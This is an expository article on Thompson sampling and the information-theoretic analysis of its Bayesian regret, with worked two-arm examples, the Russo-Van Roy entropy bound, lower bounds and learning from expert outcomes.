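# Thompson sampling and the information-theoretic analysis of its regret

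## Thompson sampling, Bayesian regret and the information measures used to study them

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling or probability matching, is a rule for making repeated decisions without knowing how good each option is. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible descriptions of its environment. In each round it draws one description at random from that distribution, takes the action that would be best if the description were true, and updates the distribution based on the result. The rule began in 1933 as a proposal for dividing subjects between two medical treatments. Technology companies now use it to choose advertisements and recommendations.

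An agent that learns by trial and error will make some poor choices, and the reward it loses by them is its regret. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a bound on the regret of Thompson sampling that depends mainly on the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best and on the information ratio, which compares the loss in a round with the information gained in it.

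### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for studying Thompson sampling is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with $K$ arms and pulls one in each of $T$ rounds. The gambler sees the random reward from that arm but not what the other arms would have given. In the Bernoulli version, the reward is either 1 or 0, and arm $k$ gives 1 with a fixed probability $\theta_k$ that the gambler does not know. For example, the arms might be banner advertisements, with a reward of 1 for each click.

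The gambler has two conflicting reasons to pull an arm. Exploiting means pulling the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, while exploring means pulling an arm whose value is still unclear, probably for a smaller immediate reward, because the result may improve later choices.

A Bayesian agent handles its ignorance with probabilities. A hypothesis $\theta$ is one candidate description of the environment; for the Bernoulli bandit it is a list of $K$ success probabilities. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability that the agent gives to each hypothesis before it has seen anything. Suppose that hypothesis $\theta$ assigns probability $q_\theta(y \mid a)$ to the outcome $y$ after action $a$. When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $y$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

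$$p(\theta \mid a, y) = \frac{p(\theta)\, q_\theta(y \mid a)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\, q_{\theta'}(y \mid a)}.$$

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next round.

A greedy agent uses these probabilities to estimate each arm's success rate and pulls the arm with the highest estimate, so it can settle on a bad arm and stop trying the others. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Before any pulls, the agent estimates each rate at 0.5. If it starts with the worst arm and wins twice, its estimate for that arm rises above 0.5 while the other estimates stay the same. It keeps pulling the worst arm, the estimate settles near 0.7, and it never tries the other two. In ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy agent often failed to settle on the best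 arm, whereas Thompson sampling had found it by the last round in the vast majority of runs.

### The algorithm

Each round of Thompson sampling has three steps.

1. Draw a hypothesis $\hat\theta_t$ from the current posterior.
2. Take the action $A_t$ with the highest expected reward under $\hat\theta_t$.
3. Observe the outcome and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

Write $A^*$ for the optimal action, the one that is best under the true hypothesis. The agent does not know the truth, so for the agent $A^*$ is a random variable. Since $\hat\theta_t$ has exactly the distribution that the agent assigns to the truth, the action that is best for $\hat\theta_t$ has exactly the distribution that the agent assigns to $A^*$. Thompson sampling therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal,

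$$\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid \text{history}),$$

and this identity, from which the name "probability matching" comes, does a good deal of the work in the proofs about the algorithm.

In the Bernoulli bandit, the agent describes its belief about each arm's success rate by a beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. The agent updates its belief about the arm it pulled by adding 1 to $\alpha$ after a success or 1 to $\beta$ after a failure.

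Suppose an agent with uniform priors has pulled arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and arm 3 five times with two successes. Its belief about arm 1 has mean 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.015. Its belief about arm 3 is Beta(3, 4), with mean 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17. A greedy agent will keep pulling arm 1 essentially forever. Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling pulls arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Arm 3's probability is 0.18 because a draw from Beta(3, 4) exceeds 0.6 that often. If the agent pulls arm 3 and succeeds, its belief becomes Beta(4, 4) and the probability of pulling the arm again rises to 0.29, while a failure lowers it to about 0.10.

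The usual simple way to make a greedy agent explore is $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which picks an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of rounds. In this example, it would try arm 2 as often as arm 3 in those rounds, even though a thousand pulls have shown that arm 2 is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling avoids that waste, provided the agent draws a success *rate* from the posterior and not a simulated reward. A simulated reward for arm 2 would be a success 40% of the time no matter how often the arm had been pulled, so the agent would never stop choosing it.

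The three steps do not require separate arms. Russo and colleagues also apply the algorithm to the problem of a commuter who must learn the fastest way to work through a network with 184,756 possible routes. A hypothesis is a list of average travel times, one for each stretch of road. The agent draws a list, computes the fastest route for it, drives that route and updates its beliefs about the roads it used. It thereby also learns about every other route that shares those roads. In their simulations, regret fell quickly under Thompson sampling and far more slowly under $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

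Thompson sampling is a heuristic. Given a prior, dynamic programming could in principle find a strategy that maximises expected total reward. It would work backwards from the last round through every possible history, which Russo and Van Roy point out is intractable for problems of practical interest. Sampling from the posterior is often easier, and approximate methods exist for cases where exact sampling is hard.

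### Origins and revival

Thompson (1933) wrote *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* at Yale's Department of Pathology, with the planning of research in mind. He granted that small samples are a poor basis for argument, but said nobody could object to using them as a guide when one has to act before more data can arrive.

His reasoning is easiest to follow as restated in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935). Let $P$ be the probability that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2, and $Q = 1 - P$. If a fraction $f$ of subjects receives treatment 1, the risk of giving treatment 1 when it is the worse one is $Qf$, and the risk for treatment 2 is $P(1-f)$. The two risks are equal exactly when $f = P$, and their sum is then $2PQ$. This argument is more about fairness than about learning, and in a single round, setting $f = P$ does not minimize the total risk.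 With $P = 0.7$ the total risk is 0.42, while giving everyone the treatment more likely to be better would carry a risk of 0.3. The difference of 0.12 is the extra immediate risk of continuing to test the treatment that looks worse.

Thompson also ran what must be among the first simulations of the algorithm, using ball bearings in the lid of a cardboard box. The numbers of bright and dull balls depended on the trials so far, and the order in which the balls lined up after a shuffle picked treatment 1 with probability exactly $P$. In one set of four runs, treatment 1 always failed and treatment 2 failed half the time. Out of 40 trials, treatment 1 was assigned 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. He extended the device to more than two treatments but conceded that he could no longer claim it chose each treatment with the probability that the treatment was best.

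Academic researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, although it was independently rediscovered several times. Russo and Van Roy date the revival to two empirical studies, from 2010 and 2011, in which Thompson sampling outperformed the best methods of the time. Theoretical guarantees followed within a few years. In 2017, Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

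### Bayesian and worst-case regret

Let $\mu_\theta(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $\theta$, and let $a^*_\theta$ be the action that maximises it. If $\theta$ is true, an agent that follows the algorithm $\pi$ for $T$ rounds has expected regret

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T, \pi \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_\theta(a^*_\theta) - \mu_\theta(A_t)\big) \,\Big|\, \theta \text{ is true}\right].$$

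The comparison is with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the first round. Bayesian regret averages this loss over the prior, and worst-case regret, or frequentist regret, takes it at the least favourable hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T, \pi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \mathrm{Reg}(T, \pi \mid \theta), \qquad \mathrm{WorstReg}(T, \pi) = \max_\theta \mathrm{Reg}(T, \pi \mid \theta).$$

For a continuous prior, an integral replaces the sum. If $R_{t,a}$ is the reward that action $a$ would bring in round $t$, Bayesian regret also equals $\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}(R_{t,A^*} - R_{t,A_t})$, where the expectation is over both the truth and chance. Russo and Van Roy use this form.

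Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can't exceed worst-case regret, and a bound on worst-case regret is also a bound on Bayesian regret under any prior. The converse is false, because worst-case regret can be much larger than Bayesian regret. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to a hypothesis under which action 1 is best and 0.01 to one under which action 2 is better by half a unit of reward. After a thousand rounds, an agent that always takes action 1 has a Bayesian regret of 5 but a worst-case regret of 500.

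Researchers have proved both worst-case and Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{NT \ln T}$ for $N$ arms. Russo and Van Roy value the Bayesian measure because it can account for what the agent already knows. For example, a commuter may well suspect that routes with fewer road segments are quicker, and a bound that depends only on the set of possible hypotheses cannot reflect the benefit of that suspicion.

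Theorists usually want regret that grows more slowly than $T$. The lecture notes *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* explain why by rewriting regret as a sum over the inferior arms, each contributing its gap (how far its mean reward falls short of the best) times the expected number of times the agent pulls it. An agent that ignores its observations pulls each arm in some fixed proportion of rounds. Unless that proportion is zero for every inferior arm, its regret is a constant times $T$. When different hypotheses make different arms uniquely best, no fixed set of proportions can avoid this under all of them. To achieve sublinear regret under every hypothesis, the agent must therefore use its observations to choose arms, and must pull the inferior arms in a shrinking share of rounds. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ averages 0.01 per round after ten thousand rounds and 0.001 after a million.

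Linear regret is weaker evidence that an agent has failed to learn. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with a fixed $\epsilon$ may know which arm is best and still lose a constant amount per round on average, because it never stops exploring. Sublinear regret requires the agent to learn only which action is best, and that may be a small part of what a hypothesis describes.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

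Relating regret to learning requires a measure of how much the agent still has to learn. Information theory provides such measures, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent thinks each arm is equally likely to be the better one.

The entropy of a random variable $X$ with finitely many values is

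$$H(X) = -\sum_x \mathbb{P}(X = x) \ln \mathbb{P}(X = x),$$

where a value of probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one value is certain, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of values, when all are equally likely. In the example $H(A^*) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. If the agent pulls arm 1 and wins, Bayes' rule gives arm 1 a probability of 0.9 of being the good one, and the entropy drops to 0.325.

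The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $P$ is from a distribution $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If a binary reward equals 1 with probability 0.9 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, then $D(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.368$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$.

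Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of $X$ from observing $Y$:

$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y), \qquad H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \mathbb{P}(Y = y)\, H(X \mid Y = y).$$

It is also the divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero when they are independent. Let $Y$ be the reward from one pull of arm 1. A win and a loss are equally likely beforehand, and each reduces the entropy of $A^*$ from 0.693 to 0.325, so the information gain about $A^*$ is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. The gain is an expected reduction in entropy, which is never negative, although a single observation can increase the entropy. For example, if the agent wins on arm 1 and then loses on it, its beliefs return to even odds and the entropy rises from 0.325 back to 0.693.

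The analysis by Russo and Van Roy leans on three facts about these quantities.

**The chain rule.** The information in a sequence of observations is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

$$I(X; Z_1, \dots, Z_T) = I(X; Z_1) + I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) + \dots + I(X; Z_T \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{T-1}).$$

Here $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the expected further reduction in the entropy of $X$ from observing $Z_2$ after $Z_1$. In the example, the first pull of arm 1 gives 0.368 nats and the second gives 0.146, for a total of 0.514. The total can never exceed the starting entropy of 0.693 nats, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

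**Mutual information as expected divergence.** One can compute the same quantity from the side of the observation, by asking how much the distribution of $Y$ would shift if one knew $X$:

$$I(X; Y) = \sum_x \mathbb{P}(X = x)\, D\big(P(Y \mid X = x) \,\|\, P(Y)\big).$$

Before the pull, the agent expects arm 1 to give a reward with probability 0.5. If it knew which arm was good, that probability would be 0.9 or 0.1. Both have a divergence of 0.368 from 0.5, so the average is 0.368, as before. An action is informative about $A^*$ exactly to the extent that knowing $A^*$ would change the agent's predictions about the action's outcome.

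**Pinsker's inequality.** A difference of means is at most the square root of half the divergence. For any function $g$ whose largest and smallest values differ by at most 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

In the example, the means 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 0.4, which is below the inequality's bound of 0.429. Regret consists of differences between mean rewards and information gain consists of divergences, so proofs use Pinsker's inequality to relate the two. The condition on $g$ is why so many theorems in this area assume rewards between 0 and 1.

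### Markov decision processes

In a bandit, a bad choice affects only one round's reward, because it does not change how the arms behave later. In reinforcement learning, actions can have lasting effects, and the standard model is the Markov decision process. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s, a)$ and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. There are two common ways to score a policy. In the episodic setting, each episode has a fixed number of steps $\tau$, and the value of a policy from state $s$ is the expected sum of rewards over one episode, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_{h=0}^{\tau-1} r(s_h, a_h) \mid s_0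 = s]$. In the discounted setting, the process never stops, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the value is $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \mid s_0 = s]$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. A hypothesis in this setting is a decision process, including its transitions and rewards, and the best response to it is a policy instead of a single action.

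## The information ratio and the entropy bound on regret

The information ratio compares regret and information gain within a single round. Let $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $I_t$ denote expectation and mutual information under the agent's posterior at the start of round $t$, and let $Y_t$ be what the agent observes after taking action $A_t$. The expected regret of the round is $r_t$, the information gain about the optimal action is $g_t$, and the information ratio is $\Gamma_t$:

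$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_t\big[R_{t,A^*} - R_{t,A_t}\big], \qquad g_t = I_t\big(A^*; (A_t, Y_t)\big), \qquad \Gamma_t = \frac{r_t^2}{g_t}.$$

If the ratio is small, the agent can expect a large loss in a round only when it also expects to learn a lot about which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the cost per bit of information about the optimum. More precisely, the cost is squared regret, and the information is measured in nats if natural logarithms are used.

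A problem with two arms and two equally likely hypotheses will serve as the example throughout. Under the first hypothesis, arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Under the second, the rates are the other way round. In the first round, Thompson sampling pulls the worse arm half the time and loses 0.4 when it does, so $r_1 = 0.2$. Knowing the truth would shift the agent's prediction for either arm from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, so the information gain is

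$$g_1 = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

The ratio is therefore $0.04 / 0.0823 \approx 0.486$.

The example also shows why the definition squares the regret. Suppose the two success rates are $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$, so that they differ by a gap $\Delta$. The first-round regret is $\Delta/2$, and for a small gap the information gain is about $\Delta^2/2$. Regret divided by information gain is then about $1/\Delta$, which grows without limit as the arms become more alike. Squared regret divided by information gain stays near 1/2. When the arms are harder to tell apart, choosing the wrong one also adds less regret, and squaring the regret makes it shrink at the same rate as the information gain.

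### The bound and its proof

Russo and Van Roy proved the following as Proposition 1 of their analysis. If $\Gamma_t \le \overline{\Gamma}$ in every round, whatever the agent has observed so far, then

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

Here $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the optimal action under the prior. The proof first bounds the regret in terms of the information gained about $A^*$, then bounds the total information gained.

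Bayesian regret is the expected sum of the per-round regrets, because averaging $r_t$ over all possible histories gives the unconditional expected regret of round $t$:

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

By the definition of the ratio, $r_t^2 = \Gamma_t\, g_t$. No action has a higher expected reward than $A^*$ under the true hypothesis, so $r_t$ is never negative and one can take the square root. Replacing $\Gamma_t$ by its upper bound gives

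$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}}\;\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{g_t}.$$

(When $g_t$ and $r_t$ are both zero, the ratio counts as zero.)

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of $T$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. It also holds when one takes expectations, so

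$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{T\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t}.$$

It remains to limit the total information gain. Write $Z_t = (A_t, Y_t)$ for the action and observation of round $t$. The average of $g_t$ over histories is the conditional mutual information $I(A^*; Z_t \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{t-1})$, and the chain rule adds these terms up:

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = I(A^*; Z_1, \dots, Z_T) = H(A^*) - H(A^* \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_T) \;\le\; H(A^*).$$

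The middle equality is the definition of mutual information. The inequality holds because the entropy remaining after $T$ rounds cannot be negative. Combining the three displays gives the bound $\sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}} \cdot \sqrt{T\, H(A^*)}$.

In the two-arm example, $H(A^*) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the information ratio is at most 1/2 at every posterior by Pinsker's inequality. Over $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, the regret bound is therefore $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.693 \times 1000} \approx 18.6$, compared with an expected regret of 200 for an agent that pulls arms at random.

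Dividing the regret bound by $T$ gives a bound on the average regret per round, $\sqrt{\overline{\Gamma} H(A^*) / T}$. In the example, this bound drops below 0.01 after about 3,500 rounds. The base of the logarithm does not affect the bound, since measuring in bits would multiply the entropy and divide the information ratio by the same number.

### Policies other than Thompson sampling

The proof never uses the fact that Thompson sampling matches its action probabilities to the posterior. That fact matters only for showing that the ratio is small in a particular problem. The bound therefore holds for any policy whose ratio has a known upper limit, and Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, stated it in that generality. Their version also replaces the upper limit by an average. For any policy $\pi$,

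$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T, \pi) \le \sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}_T(\pi)\, H(A^*)\, T}, \qquad \overline{\Gamma}_T(\pi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t].$$

The proof applies Cauchy-Schwarz to the products $\sqrt{\Gamma_t}\sqrt{g_t}$ before bounding the ratio. A policy can therefore have a high ratio in some rounds if its ratio is low in most.

For some policies the ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous. One example is the knowledge-gradient rule, which values an observation by how much it would improve the agent's next greedy choice. In a problem from Russo and Van Roy, action 1 is known to have mean reward 1/2, while action 2 has mean 3/4 with probability $p_0$ and mean 1/4 otherwise. If $p_0$ is at most 1/4, a single success with action 2 does not raise its expected reward above that of action 1. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying action 2, so the agent takes action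 1 forever and learns nothing. Its expected loss is $p_0/4$ per round, so its regret is linear. Since $r_t$ is positive while $g_t$ is zero, no finite $\overline{\Gamma}$ exists.

The same later paper also proves a version of the bound that uses information gain about the whole hypothesis $\theta$ instead of $A^*$, with $H(\theta)$ in place of $H(A^*)$. Because $\theta$ determines $A^*$, the information gain per round is at least as large and the ratio is no larger, but the entropy is also at least as large.

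The argument needs a measure of uncertainty whose expected decreases add up to no more than a fixed starting amount, but that measure doesn't have to be Shannon entropy. *A Bit Better?* (2021) reports that an otherwise identical analysis with a different information measure has produced a tighter bound for Thompson sampling.

### The exact regret in the example

The two-arm problem is simple enough to compute the regret of Thompson sampling exactly, which gives a check on the figure of 18.6.

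A success on arm 1 or a failure on arm 2 multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by $7/3$, and a failure on arm 1 or a success on arm 2 divides them by $7/3$. Whichever arm the agent pulls, the result favours the true hypothesis with probability 0.7. Let $N$ be the number of rounds so far that favoured the true hypothesis minus the number that favoured the false one. Then $N$ is a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up by 1 with probability 0.7 or down by 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent's log-odds on the true hypothesis are $N \ln(7/3)$. Thompson sampling pulls the worse arm with probability $1/(1 + (7/3)^N)$, and each such pull adds 0.4 to its expected regret.

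To add up the losses over an unlimited horizon, count the rounds that the walk spends at each value. The walk drifts upward by 0.4 per round, and it spends 2.5 rounds on average at each value $k \ge 0$. It reaches $-k$ at all only with probability $(3/7)^k$, so the average there is $2.5\,(3/7)^k$ rounds. The loss of 0.4 and the factor of 2.5 cancel, and the total regret is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1 + (7/3)^k} + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(3/7)^k}{1 + (3/7)^k} \;=\; \frac12 + 2 \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1 + (7/3)^k} \;\approx\; 1.67.$$

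The terms of the last sum begin 0.300, 0.155, 0.073 and 0.033, and they total 0.586. The agent incurs nearly all of this regret in the first fifty rounds. The bound for 1,000 rounds is about eleven times Thompson sampling's regret over infinitely many rounds, and it keeps growing with $T$ even though the regret levels off.

The two figures differ because the bound depends only on the ratio bound, the entropy and the horizon, and not on the gap between the arms. If the two rates were 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would still be $\ln 2$, the ratio at most 1/2, and the bound 18.6. But each pull would give far less information, and the same random-walk calculation puts the regret at about 11 over 1,000 rounds. A gap of about 0.04 is roughly the worst for that horizon. With a much smaller gap, mistakes add too little regret to matter, and with a much larger one, the agent finds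 the better arm quickly. As the horizon grows, the worst gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the regret at that gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as the bound does. The bound is therefore less than twice the regret on the hardest problem of this kind.

Two steps in the proof loosen the bound. The first is Cauchy-Schwarz, which is an equality only when the agent learns at an even pace. Spread evenly over 1,000 rounds, 0.693 nats is about 0.0007 nats per round, for which a ratio of 1/2 allows a regret of 0.0186 per round, or 18.6 in total. In the example, however, the first pull alone yields 0.082 nats, 12 per cent of everything there is to learn. The second step is using a ratio of 1/2 in every round, although the ratio falls as the agent learns. It is down to 0.17 once the posterior gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.9.

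The version with the average ratio avoids this second waste. If the posterior probability of the first hypothesis is $p$, Pinsker's inequality gives $\Gamma_t \le 2p(1-p)$, and $2p(1-p)$ is exactly the probability that Thompson sampling pulls the worse arm in that round. Summed over all rounds, the expected ratios therefore come to at most the expected number of wrong pulls, which is the total regret divided by the gap. Writing $\mathrm{Reg}$ for the total regret,

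$$\mathrm{Reg} \le \sqrt{H(A^*) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{\Delta}}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \mathrm{Reg} \le \frac{H(A^*)}{\Delta} = \frac{0.693}{0.4} \approx 1.73.$$

This is within four per cent of the exact value. The entropy argument can give a sharp bound here, but only if one knows the gap and tracks the information ratio as it falls.

Bubeck and Liu had already shown, in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013), that regret stays bounded in a closely related problem, where the agent knows both mean rewards but not which arm has which. They studied a form of Thompson sampling that pulls each arm once and then samples from a posterior computed for Gaussian rewards. Its regret is at most $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ at every horizon. They did not try to reduce the constant, and only the dependence on $1/\Delta$ carries over to this problem.

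### Lower bounds in terms of entropy

Whether regret must grow with $H(A^*)$ in hard problems is a separate matter from whether it can. In 2014 Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, have since supplied one. For a bandit with $K$ arms, they prove a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\, H(A^*)\, T}{\log K}},$$

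whereas the upper bound for Thompson sampling is of order $\sqrt{K\, H(A^*)\, T}$. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$, and closing that distance is an open problem.

The result can only concern the hardest problem at a given entropy, since the regret in the two-arm example does not exceed 1.67 at any horizon. It also assumes that in every round the agent's action probabilities differ from the prior distribution of $A^*$ by some minimum divergence, which is meant to express that the agent has learned something. Thompson sampling violates the literal condition in its first round, when it samples from the prior itself. Shufaro and colleagues argue that any algorithm that eventually learns the best action satisfies the condition, so presumably they intend it for later rounds.

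### What prior knowledge is worth

Russo and Van Roy call the set of possible hypotheses hard knowledge, and the probabilities the agent assigns to them soft knowledge. Bubeck and Liu proved a regret bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ for Thompson sampling. It holds for every prior over rewards between 0 and 1, so it stays the same even when the agent's soft knowledge improves.

The entropy bound improves when the prior favours one arm. In the two-arm problem, if the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that arm 1 is better, the entropy is 0.325 nats and the bound for 1,000 rounds falls from 18.6 at even odds to 12.7. With a prior probability of 0.99 the bound is 5.3, and with 0.999 it is 2.0. For a fixed horizon, the bound goes to zero as $H(A^*)$ does, but more slowly, because it is proportional to the square root of the entropy. Halving the entropy lowers the bound by only 29 per cent, and moving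 from even odds to 99 to 1 removes 92 per cent of the entropy but only 72 per cent of the bound.

The regret bound depends on uncertainty about the optimal action, which can be zero even when the agent is very uncertain about other things. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that may show a customer any selection of $n$ products. The customer takes her favourite of those on display, and the shop's reward is her satisfaction with it. The shop does not know how she ranks the products. With ten products there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and if all are equally likely, the entropy of the ranking is 15.1 nats. But displaying everything is optimal under every ranking, so if the shop breaks ties in favour of the full display, $H(A^*) = 0$ and the bound is zero. An algorithm designed to learn the whole ranking might instead withhold her favourite to learn her second choice, which would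 lower the reward for no benefit.

Before this result, according to Russo and Van Roy, no regret bound for any algorithm depended on the agent's uncertainty about which action is optimal. The closest precedent was a 2013 bound by Li for a family of related algorithms. It depended on the entropy of the distribution of mean rewards, which is never smaller than $H(A^*)$ and can be much larger. Li's bound also grew as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$.

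The dependence on $H(A^*)$ also has a drawback. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) points out that this entropy can grow without limit as the number of actions increases, and that it becomes infinite when actions form a continuum.

### Data from an expert

An agent can also reduce its entropy before it starts to act by observing someone who already knows what to do. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that receives a list $D$ of $N$ outcomes from an expert who always takes the optimal action. The learner sees the outcomes but not the actions that produced them. It can still apply Bayes' rule, by asking how probable each outcome would be under each hypothesis if the expert took the action that is best under that hypothesis:

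$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{n=1}^{N} q_\theta\big(y_n \mid a^*_\theta\big).$$

Thompson sampling then starts from this posterior instead of the original prior, and its regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}\, T\, \big(H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)\big)}.$$

The proof applies the entropy bound to each possible list of outcomes, using the posterior as the prior, and averages the results. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average entropy of $A^*$ after seeing $D$ is $H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)$. The theorem shows that the data lowers an upper bound on regret, which is a weaker claim than the paper's summary that agents reduce their regret by exactly the useful information in the data.

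How much the data helps depends on the problem, and in the two-arm example it does not help at all. The expert succeeds 70 per cent of the time under either hypothesis, so the learner stays at even odds no matter how many outcomes it sees. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the expert's outcomes are uninformative in every problem where the best action has the same outcome distribution under all hypotheses. If the learner could also see which arm the expert pulled, one observation would reveal $A^*$ and reduce the entropy to zero.

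The outcomes in the example become useful if arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7 when it is the better arm. A long run of successes then suggests that the expert is pulling arm 2. One outcome provides about 0.03 nats of information. Ten outcomes reduce the expected entropy from 0.693 to 0.439 nats, which lowers the regret bound by a fifth before the learner pulls an arm.

The simulations in the paper follow the same pattern. In each, the learner had 500 candidate bandits with 50 arms. When the candidates differed only in the order of their arms, expert outcomes did not reduce the regret of Thompson sampling. When every candidate had different reward distributions, 2,000 expert outcomes brought regret close to zero from the first round. In a third set of problems, the best arm of the true bandit always gave the same reward, which made the true bandit easy to recognise, and five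 expert outcomes were enough to eliminate regret in every run.

All of this assumes that the expert takes the optimal action. If it does not, the learner applies Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihood, and more data can make it more confident in a false hypothesis. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that an expert that mixes in enough misleading outcomes can cause linear regret. An expert that is merely incompetent can also increase regret. In a further simulation, the expert took the optimal action only half the time and otherwise acted at random. A learner that trusted the expert, and could choose in each round whether to learn from the expert's outcome or its own, had high and persistent regret in the problems where expert outcomes would have been most informative. A learner that treated the expert's policy as another unknown came to rely on its own observations instead.

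## How large the information ratio is in standard problems

Calculating a number from the entropy bound requires an upper bound on the information ratio that holds at every posterior. This upper bound varies greatly between problems, mostly depending on how much the outcome of one action reveals about the others. Russo and Van Roy derived upper bounds for four kinds of problem, rewriting the ratio in the same way each time.

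### Regret and information as sums over pairs of actions

Fix a round, let $K$ be the number of actions, and let $p_a$ be the posterior probability that action $a$ is optimal. Define

$$\delta_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_t[R_a \mid A^* = b] - \mathbb{E}_t[R_a],$$

the amount by which the agent's estimate of the reward from $a$ would change if it learned that $b$ was optimal. Thompson sampling picks $a$ with probability $p_a$, and the draw depends only on the agent's beliefs, not on the truth. The expected reward of the round is therefore $\sum_a p_a \mathbb{E}_t[R_a]$, while the optimal action would earn $\sum_a p_a \mathbb{E}_t[R_a \mid A^* = a]$ in expectation. Subtracting gives

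$$r_t = \sum_a p_a\, \delta_{aa}.$$

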